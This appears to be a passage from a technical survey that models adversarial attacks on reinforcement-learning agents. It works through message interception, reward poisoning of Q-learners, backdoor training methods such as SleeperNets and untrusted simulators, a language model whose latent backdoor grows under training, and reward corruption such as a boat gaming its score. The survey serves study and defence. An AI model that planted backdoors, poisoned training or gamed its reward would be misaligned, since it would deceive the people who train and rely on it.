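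He and colleagues (2023) kept the Nash equilibrium and restricted the attackers instead. According to Han and colleagues, the 2023 proof that an equilibrium exists requires each attacker to give a different report in every state. This rules out the constant report that causes the difficulty above, but a real attacker would have no reason to avoid sending one. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the 2023 method withstood false observations but not a hostile teammate, which it had not been trained against.

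Han and colleagues also trained teams and attackers together. In a task where agents have to spread out over several landmarks, their team scored −401 against attackers that had learned to make false reports. Teams trained with three other methods scored between −516 and −572 against the same attackers, and between −382 and −391 without any attack. But the attackers had trained alongside Han and colleagues' own team. Training a new attacker against each finished team would be a harder test.

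Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks*, adapted four single-agent defences to QMIX, including the smoothness penalty and alternating training (ATLA). They used four StarCraft maps and attacked every agent at every step. For alternating training, they built an opposing team. Its actions are changes to the victims' observations, and its rewards are the negatives of the victims' rewards. The defended teams trained for 405,000 steps and the undefended ones for 205,000, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the defence.

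### Still a Dec-POMDP?

The models of Yuan, Li and Han and their colleagues each have a single reward function $R$ in the tuple, which makes them look like Dec-POMDPs. The attacker's opposing goal appears only in the objective, where the team maximises and the attacker minimises. Once both sides can choose their policies, each model describes a POSG, and a modeller can write it as one by adding a player with reward $-R$:

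| Model | What the added player sees | Changes to the state and the time step |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | state, joint action, attacks left | add the budget to the state; the attacker moves after the team |
| Li and colleagues | all types and the hostile agent's history | add the hidden types to the state; everyone moves at once |
| Han and colleagues | true state | the attacker chooses all reports before the team moves |

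"Dec-POMDP" in the names of the first two therefore describes the victims. The survey by Standen and colleagues is right that a Dec-POMDP cannot represent a strategic saboteur, but it overlooks fixed saboteurs and teams of attackers, which a Dec-POMDP can represent.

The rewritten game still needs a separate player for each team member. Suppose two robots have to meet at one of two doors, and an attacker blocks one door without seeing where they are going. The team earns 1 if both robots choose the same open door. If each robot tosses its own coin, they succeed a quarter of the time whichever door is blocked, and no other pair of independent policies guarantees more. A single player controlling both robots could toss one coin for the pair and succeed half the time. The robots can do this too if they share a coin toss beforehand and keep the result secret from the attacker. Otherwise, a model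 that merges them into one player gives the team a guaranteed value of 1/2 when the robots can guarantee only 1/4.

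## Where do attacks on messages between agents fit?

Suppose the robot on the small grid has no camera. A second robot, the lookout, sees the grid and radios the first robot's current cell to it before every move. The two share a reward, so their problem is a Dec-POMDP, and with a working radio the starting cell still has a value of 0.752. An attacker could change the lookout's reports on their way to the robot, or take over the lookout and send false ones.

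### Two ways to model a message

Besides treating a report as an action of the lookout and an observation of the robot, a modeller can add a separate channel for messages. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, describe a model of this kind, which they first presented in 2003 and call the Dec-POMDP-Com. In the notation used here, with discounting instead of their fixed number of steps, it is the tuple

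$$(N,\;S,\;\{A_i\},\;\{O_i\},\;M,\;C,\;T,\;Z,\;R,\;\gamma,\;b_0),$$

where $M$ is the set of possible messages and $C(m)$ is the cost of sending $m$. An agent with nothing to say sends a null message, which is free. At each step the agents act, observe and then send messages, which arrive at once. Each agent therefore has one policy for acting and another for sending. The cost can represent bandwidth, or the risk of revealing something to a competitor, but the model gives a competitor no way to change a message.

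Adding a separate message channel to a Dec-POMDP does not let it represent more problems. Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, prove that the models with and without the channel are equivalent by splitting each step in two, much as Kaplowitz and colleagues do for the SA-MDP. In the first half, the agents act and observe. In the second, they only send messages, each agent observes what the others sent, and the team receives the penalty for communicating. An optimal policy for the new problem is also optimal for the original one. Seuken and Zilberstein prefer the separate channel for studying the effects of communication, and the plain Dec-POMDP when a message is just another action.

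### An interceptor as a player

An interceptor changes messages between a loyal sender and a loyal receiver. Neither model has a place for one, but a POSG can represent it by adding one more player and one more moment to the construction of Seuken and Zilberstein:

| Moment | State | Who chooses | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $s$ | the lookout picks a message $m$ | the state becomes $(s,m)$ |
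| 2 | $(s,m)$ | the interceptor picks $\tilde m$ from an allowed set $B(m)$ | the robot observes only $\tilde m$, and the state becomes $\bar s$ |
| 3 | $\bar s$ | the robot picks a move $a$ | the team earns $R(s,a)/\gamma^{2/3}$, and the next state $s'$ arrives |

As before, $\bar s$ is a dummy copy of $s$, and the discount factor is now $\gamma^{1/3}$ per moment. The interceptor's reward is the negative of the team's. The lookout never learns which message arrived. If the interceptor follows a fixed rule, the game reduces to a Dec-POMDP.

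Suppose the interceptor can turn "cell 2" into "cell 3" and vice versa, but can't change any other report. If the lookout reports cells literally, the robot is in the same position as when an attacker falsified the robot's own sensor, and can guarantee 0.666. Unlike a sensor, the lookout can choose what to say, so the two robots can agree beforehand that "cell 4" means cell 3, because the robot never needs to enter cell 4. "Cell 2" and "cell 3" then both mean cell 2, so swapping them changes nothing.

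| What the interceptor can do | How the lookout reports | Value the team can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | literally | 0.752 |
| Swap "cell 2" and "cell 3" | literally | 0.666 |
| Swap "cell 2" and "cell 3" | "cell 4" means cell 3 | 0.752 |
| Replace any report with any other | in any code | about 0.64 |

In the last row, the interceptor can send the same report at every step, so the robot has to move without learning anything from the reports. Its best plan is to go right three times and then down.

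Goldman and Zilberstein prove that, if all messages cost the same and the agents' observations together reveal the state, no language does better than reporting observations. In their model, every message arrives as sent. The grid example shows that a code can do better than literal reports when there is an interceptor.

### Senders who lie

A hostile lookout is a player with reward $-R$, and a false report is one of its ordinary actions, so representing it requires no extra moment or allowed set. If the robot knows the lookout is hostile, it can ignore the reports and still earn about 0.64. A robot that trusts the lookout may earn nothing, because a report of "cell 3" when it is in cell 2 sends it into the hole.

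In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) exploited this kind of trust by training a self-interested agent against a frozen cooperative team. The agents had to cover an area or find paths through a grid, and each one sent its neighbours a list of numbers encoding what it saw. The self-interested agent learned to send messages that manipulated the others, and it significantly outperformed the team. It wasn't rewarded for harming the others, but manipulating them increased its own reward because the agents were competing for limited rewards or space. To interpret the messages, the researchers trained a decoder that reconstructs an honest agent's observation from its message.

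The survey by Standen and colleagues lists Blumenkamp and Prorok's attack under the Dec-POMDP, while Blumenkamp and Prorok call their model a stochastic game. By the definitions used here it is a POSG, because each agent has its own reward and observations, with an added component that specifies which agents can communicate. The attack therefore does use a framework marked "yes" for malicious communications in the survey's table.

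Lying and rewriting are also harder to separate than the survey's categories suggest. In both papers that Standen and colleagues list under rewritten messages, the attacker controls the sender rather than intercepting its messages. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2021), a hostile team member moves as usual and works out the message it would normally send, then adds a harmful change. In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), one vehicle or drone adds a small change to its own message.

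A modeller can represent an attacker who alters messages as a hostile sender with a restricted choice of messages, or as an interceptor who knows only what the sender knows. Both give the same game as long as the hostile sender otherwise behaves loyally. The location of the attack matters more when there are several receivers, because a change at the source reaches all of them, while an interceptor near one receiver can alter just that receiver's copy.

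### Frameworks that name the attack

The survey proposes two frameworks to make such attacks explicit. The observation-adversarial POSG adds four components to a POSG for each agent $i$:

| Component | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| $v_i$ | how the attacker changes the agent's observation |
| $\Theta_i$ | timing: in which states it does so |
| $\Delta_i$ | size: how far any one element of the observation may change |
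| $\Sigma_i$ | scope: which elements change |

The action-robust POSG has the first three components, applied to the agent's action, but not scope. (Both definitions also compare $\Theta_i$ with a threshold $\alpha$ that neither tuple includes.)

Both frameworks can represent a rewritten message. The action-robust framework treats it as a change to what the sender transmits, and the observation-adversarial framework treats it as a change to a single receiver's copy. The observation-adversarial framework can also use $\Sigma_i$ to restrict the attack to messages, while the action-robust framework has no component that specifies whether the attacker changes the message, the movement or both.

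The 2025 journal version, by Standen and colleagues, proposes only one framework, the Adversarial POSG. The 2026 variant of this framework has the six adversarial components described earlier. Standen and colleagues give each agent its own reward function in the long version of the 2026 paper, but define the same environment as a Dec-POMDP with communication in the short version. The two definitions are equivalent if all the agents have the same reward.

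An ordinary POSG can represent every attack that these frameworks can. If the attacker's functions are fixed, they only change the probabilities of observations or transitions. If the attacker chooses how to change a message, it is the interceptor from the table above. The limits on size and scope then define the set $B(m)$ of allowed messages, and the timing determines when that set contains anything besides $m$.

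The 2026 tuple is narrower than a POSG in one respect. Its function $v^m$ takes only the message as input, but the attack in the paper computes the change from the victim's whole observation. The same message can therefore be changed differently in different situations, which $v^m$ as defined can't represent. A player in a POSG can base its choice on everything it observes.

What the larger tuples add is clarity, since a POSG hides the limits on an attacker in its action sets.

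### How much damage altered messages do

Tu and colleagues studied object detection, not reinforcement learning, so their agents make no sequence of decisions. In one of their experiments, self-driving vehicles with laser scanners share what they see, encoded as the intermediate output of a neural network. One vehicle attacks another by changing its own message slightly, with full knowledge of the network. The scores measure detection accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100:

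| Vehicles, including the attacker | No attack | One attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 |

Random changes of the same size had no effect. The attack weakens as the group grows because messages from honest agents dilute the false one. With two attackers among four vehicles, accuracy fell to 39.0 when the attackers worked separately and to 28.3 when they planned their changes together. Xue and colleagues assume that hostile agents avoid coordinating in order to stay hidden, so their tests may understate the worst case.

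Xue and colleagues trained their attacker by reinforcement learning to minimise the team's reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the normal message. The attacker had no access to the victims' networks. They found that many leading methods for learning to communicate were vulnerable.

In the 2026 experiments, Standen and colleagues combined five tasks, two ways of communicating and three attack rates to create the thirty scenarios mentioned earlier. The largest task has up to 20 vehicles crossing four junctions, each of which can only stop or go. The table shows the results when the vehicles shared their full observations and the attacks hit about half of the time steps. Each rule determines both the victim and when the attack occurs.

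| Rule for choosing whom and when to attack | Attacked actions that changed | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.14 |
| Ratio of the victim's highest and lowest action values | 100% | 0.16 |
| Gap between those values | 96% | 15.2 |
| Sensitivity to messages (the 2026 method, stronger variant) | 99% | 18.0 |

One attack changed every action it targeted but was almost harmless. With only two actions, a successful attack always produces the other one, so the damage depends on which vehicle the attack hits and when. This is good evidence for describing the choice of victim and the timing explicitly. However, the 2026 method was not always the best. When attacks hit three quarters of the steps, it caused at most about 15 collisions, while the rule based on the gap caused 22.

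Attacks did much less damage to teams that used RIAL, a method in which agents learn to choose from a small set of messages. On the same task, no attack on these teams caused more than 0.67 collisions per run.

Some teams did better under attack. In a navigation task where three agents had to find a location, the team that shared observations scored 1.56 without an attack. The stronger variant of the 2026 attack raised this to 1.98 when it targeted a quarter of the steps, and lowered it to 0.48 when it targeted three quarters. Standen and colleagues conclude that their assumption that the teams were well trained was inaccurate.

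An attack that uses only information the team already has can't improve an optimal team, because the team could have behaved the same way without the attack. The attack also relies on the victim's own estimates to decide which action is worst, so if those estimates are wrong, it may push the victim towards a better action. The damage in such a test therefore depends partly on how well the team was trained.

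### Defences

Xue and colleagues defend a team with a filter that estimates which messages are false, then tries to reconstruct the originals. Attackers who know about the filter can adapt to it, so Xue and colleagues treat the problem as a game between attacker and defender. Their method keeps a growing collection of policies for each side instead of only the latest one. Each round, it finds an equilibrium between the two collections, trains a new best reply for each side, and adds that reply to the side's collection.

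In the crossed-wires example, once the collections contain both "right" and "down" for the robot and both wire settings for the attacker, the equilibrium is the random mixture worth 0.376, and the cycle of replies stops. Xue and colleagues report that their method significantly improves robustness. With neural networks, though, each new reply is only approximately the best one, so the equilibrium is also approximate.

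Tu and colleagues trained their detection model on attacked messages. With four vehicles, a model trained against one attacker scored 90.0 against one attacker but 75.3 against three. A model trained against three attackers scored 88.5 against three, and its score barely fell when there was no attack. These attackers improved their message only once per frame, so an attacker with more computing time might do more damage.

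Standen and colleagues suggest that if there are only a few valid messages, the receiver can replace each message it receives with the nearest valid one. The RIAL messages in their experiments were points at least 2 units apart, and the attacker could move a message by at most 1 unit, so this correction would have undone almost every change. In the POSG, the correction reduces the allowed set $B(m)$ to $m$ alone. An attacker could get around it only by replacing one valid message with another, which requires a larger change.

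A certified defence comes with a proof that it works against every attack within stated limits, including attacks nobody has tried. Standen and colleagues take their single-victim setting from Sun and colleagues' work on such defences, *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Multi-agent Communication* (2023). For example, suppose five lookouts all report the robot's cell, and an interceptor can rewrite any two of the reports. At least three reports are still true, so a robot that follows the majority gets the full 0.752 whatever the interceptor does. If the interceptor can rewrite three, the majority may be false.

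Tu and colleagues tried a related idea, without a proof, in which each vehicle takes the median of the messages instead of the average. With four vehicles, this raised accuracy under attack from 52.3 to 67.7, but lowered accuracy without an attack from 89.9 to 87.1. The median discards some useful information from vehicles that see something the others don't. Majority voting has a similar limitation. It requires several agents to report the same fact, but teams often communicate because each member sees something different.

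## Can the frameworks represent attacks on rewards and on learning?

Most of the attacks so far target a victim that has finished learning and no longer uses its rewards. A victim that is still learning uses its rewards to update its policy, so an attacker who controls those rewards can often choose the policy it ends up with.

### Score or signal

In an MDP, the reward function determines the value of each policy, but the definition doesn't require the agent to receive the reward. A robot that knows the grid can work out its best route from $R$ and $T$ in advance, then follow it without receiving any rewards. In other descriptions, such as the one in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020), the agent observes its reward after each action. "Reward" can therefore mean either a score that we use to judge behaviour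 or a signal that the agent receives.

If an attacker replaces the reward at the charging station with 0, a robot whose fixed policy depends only on its cell still arrives as often as before. The value of its starting cell is 0.752 under the original rewards and 0 under the altered ones. McMahan and colleagues' meta-MDP and defence game both use the altered rewards. This makes sense if the reward is something of value, such as a payment that the attacker diverts, but not if it only measures whether the robot arrived.

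A fixed policy can still be vulnerable if it reads rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) define a policy as a function of everything the agent has observed, which treats rewards like any other observation. A robot with the fixed rule "if the last run received no reward, take another route" will change route if an attacker forges a reward of 0. A learning algorithm is also a fixed rule of this kind, because its program stays the same while the rewards change the numbers in its memory. An attacker who knows the program therefore faces a fixed victim, and the attacker's problem is again an MDP if the state includes the victim's memory.

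### Poisoning a learner step by step

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for Q-learning. The learner keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it updates one entry:

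$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\delta+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the reward.

Suppose $\alpha=0.5$, and the robot's estimate for going right in cell 2 is 0.6. Its estimates for the other actions there are still 0, and its best estimate in cell 3 is 0.9. The robot goes right into cell 3, and the true reward for the move is 0. Without an attack, the new estimate is $0.5\times0.6+0.5\times(0+0.9\times0.9)=0.705$. If the attacker adds $\delta=-1.6$ to the reward, the new estimate is −0.095, and "right" has the lowest estimate in cell 2. If the attacker can change a reward by at most 1, the same result takes three visits, which lower the estimate to 0.205, then 0.008, then −0.091.

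The change that the attacker needs depends on the robot's current table, so the table has to be part of the attacker's state:

$$\xi_t=(s_t,\;a_t,\;s_{t+1},\;r_t,\;Q_t).$$

The attacker's action is a number $\delta_t$ between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. The environment's probabilities and the learner's update rule determine the probabilities of the next state $\xi_{t+1}$, so the attacker's problem is an MDP. (If the learning rate changes over time, the state must also include the time step.) This MDP is much larger than the meta-MDP for a frozen robot, because even on the small grid the table has 24 entries that can be any real number. The polynomial-time result for the meta-MDP doesn't cover it.

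The limit $\Delta$ determines which policies the attacker can teach. Changes of at most $\Delta$ per step can shift a long-run estimate by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ in either direction, so the attacker can't reverse the order of two actions if the gap between their true values is more than $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also prove that the attack can succeed if $\Delta$ is more than $(1+\gamma)/2$ times the gap. For an attacker who wants the robot to go down in cell 2, the gap is $0.857-0.154$, or about 0.702. The attack fails if $\Delta$ is below 0.035 and can succeed if it is above 0.667, but the theorems don't cover the values in between.

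Their main result is about speed. A non-adaptive attacker changes rewards by a fixed rule that ignores the table. It then has to wait for the learner's random exploration to reach the states it wants to corrupt, which can take a number of steps exponential in the number of states. An adaptive attacker can use the rewards to lure the learner to those states, starting with the farthest one. If it wants to control the action in $k$ states and can make changes as large as it needs, the expected number of steps on which the learner disagrees with the target policy is at most

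$$k\,\frac{|S||A|H}{1-\varepsilon}+\frac{|A|}{1-\varepsilon}\Big(\frac{|A|}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{k}D_\varepsilon .$$

$H$ is the maximum length of a run, $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the learner explores at random, and $D_\varepsilon$ is the expected travel time between the two states that are farthest apart. Only $k$ appears as an exponent, so on grids the bound is polynomial in the number of states if $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of that number.

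On a chain of five states, the non-adaptive attack took about 9,430 steps and the adaptive one 30.4. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the limit was 0.2 for the non-adaptive attacker and 1 for the adaptive one. When both had a limit of 2, on chains of 3 to 12 states, the number of steps still grew exponentially with the number of states for the non-adaptive attack, but only linearly for the adaptive one. With a limit of 0.1, seeing the table gave the attacker no advantage.

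### Poisoning the environment in advance

A non-adaptive attacker is fixed, so the learner faces a single altered MDP. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, study an attacker who knows the original MDP and changes either its rewards or its transitions. The victim either plans in the altered MDP or learns from it, and the attacker doesn't need to know the learning algorithm, only that it learns reasonably well. The attacker looks for the smallest change that makes a target policy better than every other policy by a margin $\epsilon$. The attacker only has to compare the target with policies that differ from it in one state, which takes 18 comparisons instead of 4,095 in an MDP with six states and four actions.

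Changing rewards can always make the target policy the best one if the size of the changes is unlimited, but changing only transitions may not. For example, if the target policy's action gives a reward of 0 in every state and every other action gives 1, the target policy averages 0 whatever the transitions are, so it can never be the best policy. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020) extends the analysis to attackers who can change rewards and transitions.

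Even reward attacks can require too much tampering when the learner generalises between actions. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong et al., 2026) studies linear MDPs, where each reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. For example, a car might steer left, straight or right, with its steering angle (−1, 0 or 1) as the only feature apart from a constant. The modelled reward for going straight is then always the average of the other two. No choice of weights makes "straight" the single best action, so a one-step attack can't teach the car to prefer it.

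They turn this idea into an exact test. The attacker must leave the rewards along the target policy unchanged and find weights that make every alternative policy worse by some positive margin. If such weights exist, the total amount of tampering grows more slowly than the number of episodes, because the learner deviates from the target policy less and less often. If they don't, it grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a learner with no defence.

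The test was tried on simulated control tasks, using learned features that make each task approximately linear. Attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of the cases that the test labelled vulnerable, and failed in 88% to 95% of those it labelled robust. However, the features varied between training runs, so the test could label the same task vulnerable in one run and robust in another. The results are good evidence about the learned features, but they don't show that a given task is safe.

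For an ordinary table with a per-step limit $\Delta$, they recover the 2020 threshold of $(1+\gamma)/2$ times the gap. Some attacks can succeed below this threshold. On the five-state chain it is 0.132, but Zhang, Ma and colleagues found attacks that succeeded with a limit of 0.1. They measured how quickly the learner adopted the target policy and put no limit on the total cost.

Poisoning can also target the data that developers use to infer rewards. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) is about attacks on the human preferences used to train language models.

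### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into the victim. The victim behaves normally until it observes a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and then takes a target action $a^+$. Training the victim to respond this way is an attack on learning, while placing the trigger after deployment is an observation attack on a frozen policy.

Early methods added the trigger to some training observations, then rewarded the agent with $+c$ for the target action and $-c$ for any other. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, prove that for some MDPs no fixed $c$ works. In one example, later rewards outweigh the bonus. In another, the agent learns to take a slow route because it meets more triggers there, which makes the attack noticeable. Their solution is to cancel the future. In a triggered state, the reward becomes

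$$R'=\mathbf 1[a=a^+]-\gamma V_\pi(s').$$

The Bellman equation adds $\gamma V_\pi(s')$ back, so the value of a triggered state is exactly the probability that the agent takes $a^+$. An optimal agent therefore always takes $a^+$ in triggered states, and its behaviour in ordinary states remains optimal. In practice, the attacker estimates $V_\pi$ from recorded episodes.

This altered problem is not strictly an MDP for the learner, because $R'$ depends on the learner's current policy $\pi$. As with the Q-table, a modeller can still write the attacker's problem as an MDP by including the learner's policy in the state.

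The method also requires rewards that may look suspicious. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, this attack and an earlier one produced rewards from −5 to 6. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, show that clipping rewards to the normal range can defeat both. For example, suppose one action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the target action $a^+$ ends the run. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first action is worth 9 and the attacker can make $a^+$ worth at most 1, so the agent still prefers the first. Their own attack, Q-Incept, instead finds recorded steps where the agent did well, adds the trigger to the observation, and replaces the recorded action with $a^+$. The agent then learns that $a^+$ leads to good results when the trigger is present.

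In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the attacker supplies the simulator in which the victim trains but can neither see nor change the rewards. If the agent ignores the trigger, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones. If the agent obeys by taking $a^+$, the simulator removes the trigger and lets the agent choose again, so it loses nothing. As long as random actions are worse than sensible ones, the best policy in this simulator always obeys the trigger and is also the best policy for the original task.

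| Tasks | Time steps with a trigger | How often the trigger works | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three simulated robots | 1% | 92–99% | 20–66% |
| Four Atari games | 0.3% | 98–99.9% | 100% |

The earlier attacks could read and change rewards. The Atari comparison is the fairer one, because Rathbun and colleagues themselves had to adapt the earlier attacks to the robots' continuous actions. Agents with the new backdoor performed about as well as clean ones when there was no trigger. The backdoor also worked on physical robots, where it made one accelerate into a crossing and crash, but the evidence comes from demonstrations rather than success rates over many trials. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) addresses another obstacle to attacking real robots, where an attacker may control the camera image but not the other sensors.

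The malicious simulator follows a fixed rule, so an ordinary MDP can represent what the learner faces. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), a paper on defences, describes a 2025 backdoor attack by Vyas and colleagues that directly edits the parameters of a trained policy. None of the five tuples contains the policy, so none has a component that this attack changes. The paper also describes BackdooRL, a backdoor attack whose trigger is a sequence of moves by an opponent. A stochastic game can represent this trigger once training is over.

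An attacker may not need to interfere with the reinforcement learning. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), the attacker poisons a language model beforehand, and ordinary training then strengthens the hidden behaviour. The attacker has no access to the reward function or the training program, but does control an outside server that the model consults. An MDP can represent the server as part of the environment, but its tuple again leaves out the learner's starting point, which here is the poisoned model.

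### When the true reward is hidden

A poisoned learner optimises one reward while its owner cares about another. Everitt and colleagues put both into a corrupt reward MDP:

$$(S,\;A,\;\mathcal R,\;T,\;\dot R,\;C).$$

$\mathcal R$ is the set of possible rewards, $\dot R(s)$ is the true reward in state $s$, and $C$ is a corruption function. The agent observes $\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s))$ but is scored on the total of $\dot R$. The reward can be corrupted without an attacker. In one example, a boat in a racing game collects points by circling in a lagoon while losing every race. In another, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) adds that a reward function learned from an imperfect human expert can be corrupt in the same sense.

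Without further assumptions, the agent can't reliably overcome the corruption. Suppose the robot on the grid observes a reward of 1 at the charging station and 0 in the hole. The reward channel may be accurate, or it may be inverted, so that the hole is the true goal. The robot observes the same things in both cases. If it ends up at the station with probability $p$ and in the hole otherwise, it loses $1-p$ in the first case and $p$ in the second, compared with a robot that knows the true rewards. One of these losses is at least 1/2, and the worst possible loss is 1.

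The general theorem uses the same mirror image. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so every true reward function $\dot R$ has a reverse, $1-\dot R$, and some corruption function makes the two look identical to the agent. A policy that earns more true reward in one world earns correspondingly less in the other. Regret is the shortfall in true reward compared with the best policy for the actual world. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is therefore at least half that of the worst policy.

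A POMDP can represent this problem once the modeller gives each possible world a probability. The hidden state includes the true reward function and the corruption function. The agent observes the corrupted reward but is scored on the true reward. The problem is hard because information is missing, and a more general framework wouldn't supply it.

Limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough either. Everitt and colleagues construct problems with at most two corrupt states in which an agent that uses Bayes' rule to reason about corruption still does almost as badly as possible. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.99 per step, where the maximum loss is 1. The agent learns about a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it never gets independent evidence that a corrupt state's observed reward is too high.

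The agent can solve this problem with independent evidence about a state's reward. If at most $q$ states give corrupt information, the agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can assess from a known safe state or from more than $2q$ different states. In the second case it takes a majority vote, as the robot did with five lookouts and two forged reports. Stories, occasional careful human evaluations and an expert's behaviour can all provide such evidence, because they give information about states other than the current one. The proof holds only if the agent can also reach every state, so it doesn't cover a grid with a hole that ends the run.

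The corruption function depends only on the state and its true reward, so it can represent a broken sensor or an attacker who falsifies rewards by a fixed rule, but not an attacker who chooses each change by looking at the learner's Q-table.

### Adversarial MDPs and regret

"Adversarial MDP" has different meanings. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it is the single MDP with false rewards that an attacker builds for the learner. In online learning theory, it is a series of MDPs that can differ between episodes. According to *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, the word "adversarial" in that theory comes from work on "adversarial bandits", and the goal there is to do well against every possible opponent, hostile or not.

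Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, give a typical definition. Before the first episode, the environment fixes loss functions $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_T$ and transition functions $P_1,\dots,P_T$. It may know the learner's algorithm, but it can't react to what happens later. In each episode the learner picks a policy $\pi_t$, and its regret is

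$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\max_\pi\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T\big(\ell_t(\pi_t)-\ell_t(\pi)\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell_t(\pi)$ is the expected loss of policy $\pi$ in episode $t$. The learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, since its average loss then approaches that of the best fixed policy or falls below it.

If only the losses change, a learner can achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ however the environment chooses them. If the transitions can change arbitrarily too, worst-case regret is at least of order $\min\{T,\sqrt{2^L T}\}$ for episodes of $L$ steps. With 20 steps, this bound is linear in $T$ for roughly the first million episodes. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) proved an early regret bound for the case where both change but left open whether an efficient algorithm exists. Jin and colleagues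 achieve regret of order $\sqrt T+C$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $C$ measures the total change in the transitions and need not be known in advance. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) studies environments where only some steps of an episode are adversarial, including when the learner doesn't know which.

Low regret doesn't necessarily mean that the victim has resisted an attack. Suppose an attacker moves the reward from the charging station to the hole in every episode, and the robot learns to drive into the hole. Jin and colleagues measure regret by the rewards the robot received, so by their measure it has low regret. Research on corruption-robust learning uses the original rewards, so by that measure the same robot has high regret. Under this second measure, a learner can't avoid an extra regret term for the total corruption of the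 losses.

The formula also assumes that the episodes would have been the same if the learner had chosen differently, which is false when the attacker responds to the learner's choices. Suppose that before each episode the attacker crosses the robot's wires if the robot commanded "right" in cell 2 in the previous episode, and sets them straight if it commanded "down". A robot that always commands "right" faces crossed wires and earns 0.188. In those same episodes "down" would have earned 0.564, so the robot has a regret of 0.376 per episode. But if it had always commanded "down", the attacker would have kept the wires straight and the robot would have earned nothing. The robot does best by alternating between the two commands, which earns 0.658 on average because the attacker always counters the command from the previous episode.

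Ordinary regret suits an environment whose plan is fixed in advance, however hostile that plan is. Policy regret, the measure used in the earlier experiment with images of digits, accounts for an opponent that reacts to the learner by comparing the learner's reward with what another policy would have earned after the opponent reacted to it.

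## What does it cost to solve the larger frameworks?

The POSG can represent nearly all the attacks described so far, but larger frameworks can be far harder to solve, which is a reason not to use it every time. Complexity theory measures this difficulty by how the time or memory needed grows with the size of the problem's description, here the tables of probabilities and rewards. Its results concern the worst case, so an individual problem may be much easier.

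### From one agent to a team

Solving an MDP is P-complete, whether it has a fixed number of steps or discounted rewards. P is the class of problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and "complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class.

Solving a POMDP with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only a polynomial amount of memory but may take exponential time. The problem is hard because there are so many histories. Garrido-Merchán calculates that with two actions and two observations, there are already about a million histories of length ten.

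Settling for a nearly optimal policy doesn't help in general. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm always comes within a fixed percentage of the optimum unless P equals PSPACE, which is unlikely. If the number of steps is unlimited, finding the exact optimum is undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves every case. With discounting, an algorithm can still get as close to the optimum as desired, because distant rewards hardly count.

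A Dec-POMDP is even harder to solve. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) proves that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents when there are fewer steps than states. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. NEXP-complete problems, the hardest in this class, provably have no polynomial-time algorithm and probably take doubly exponential time to solve.

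Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a Dec-POMDP. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of certain types can fill an $n\times n$ grid when only some types may be neighbours. In the Dec-POMDP, the environment picks two positions and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile type, and the team loses 1 if the two tiles break a rule. The agents can be sure of losing nothing only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. For $n=1{,}024$, revealing the positions takes 40 steps, but the tiling has more than a million tiles. A single agent who saw both positions could name two tiles that fit together, so the difficulty comes from each agent seeing only its own position.

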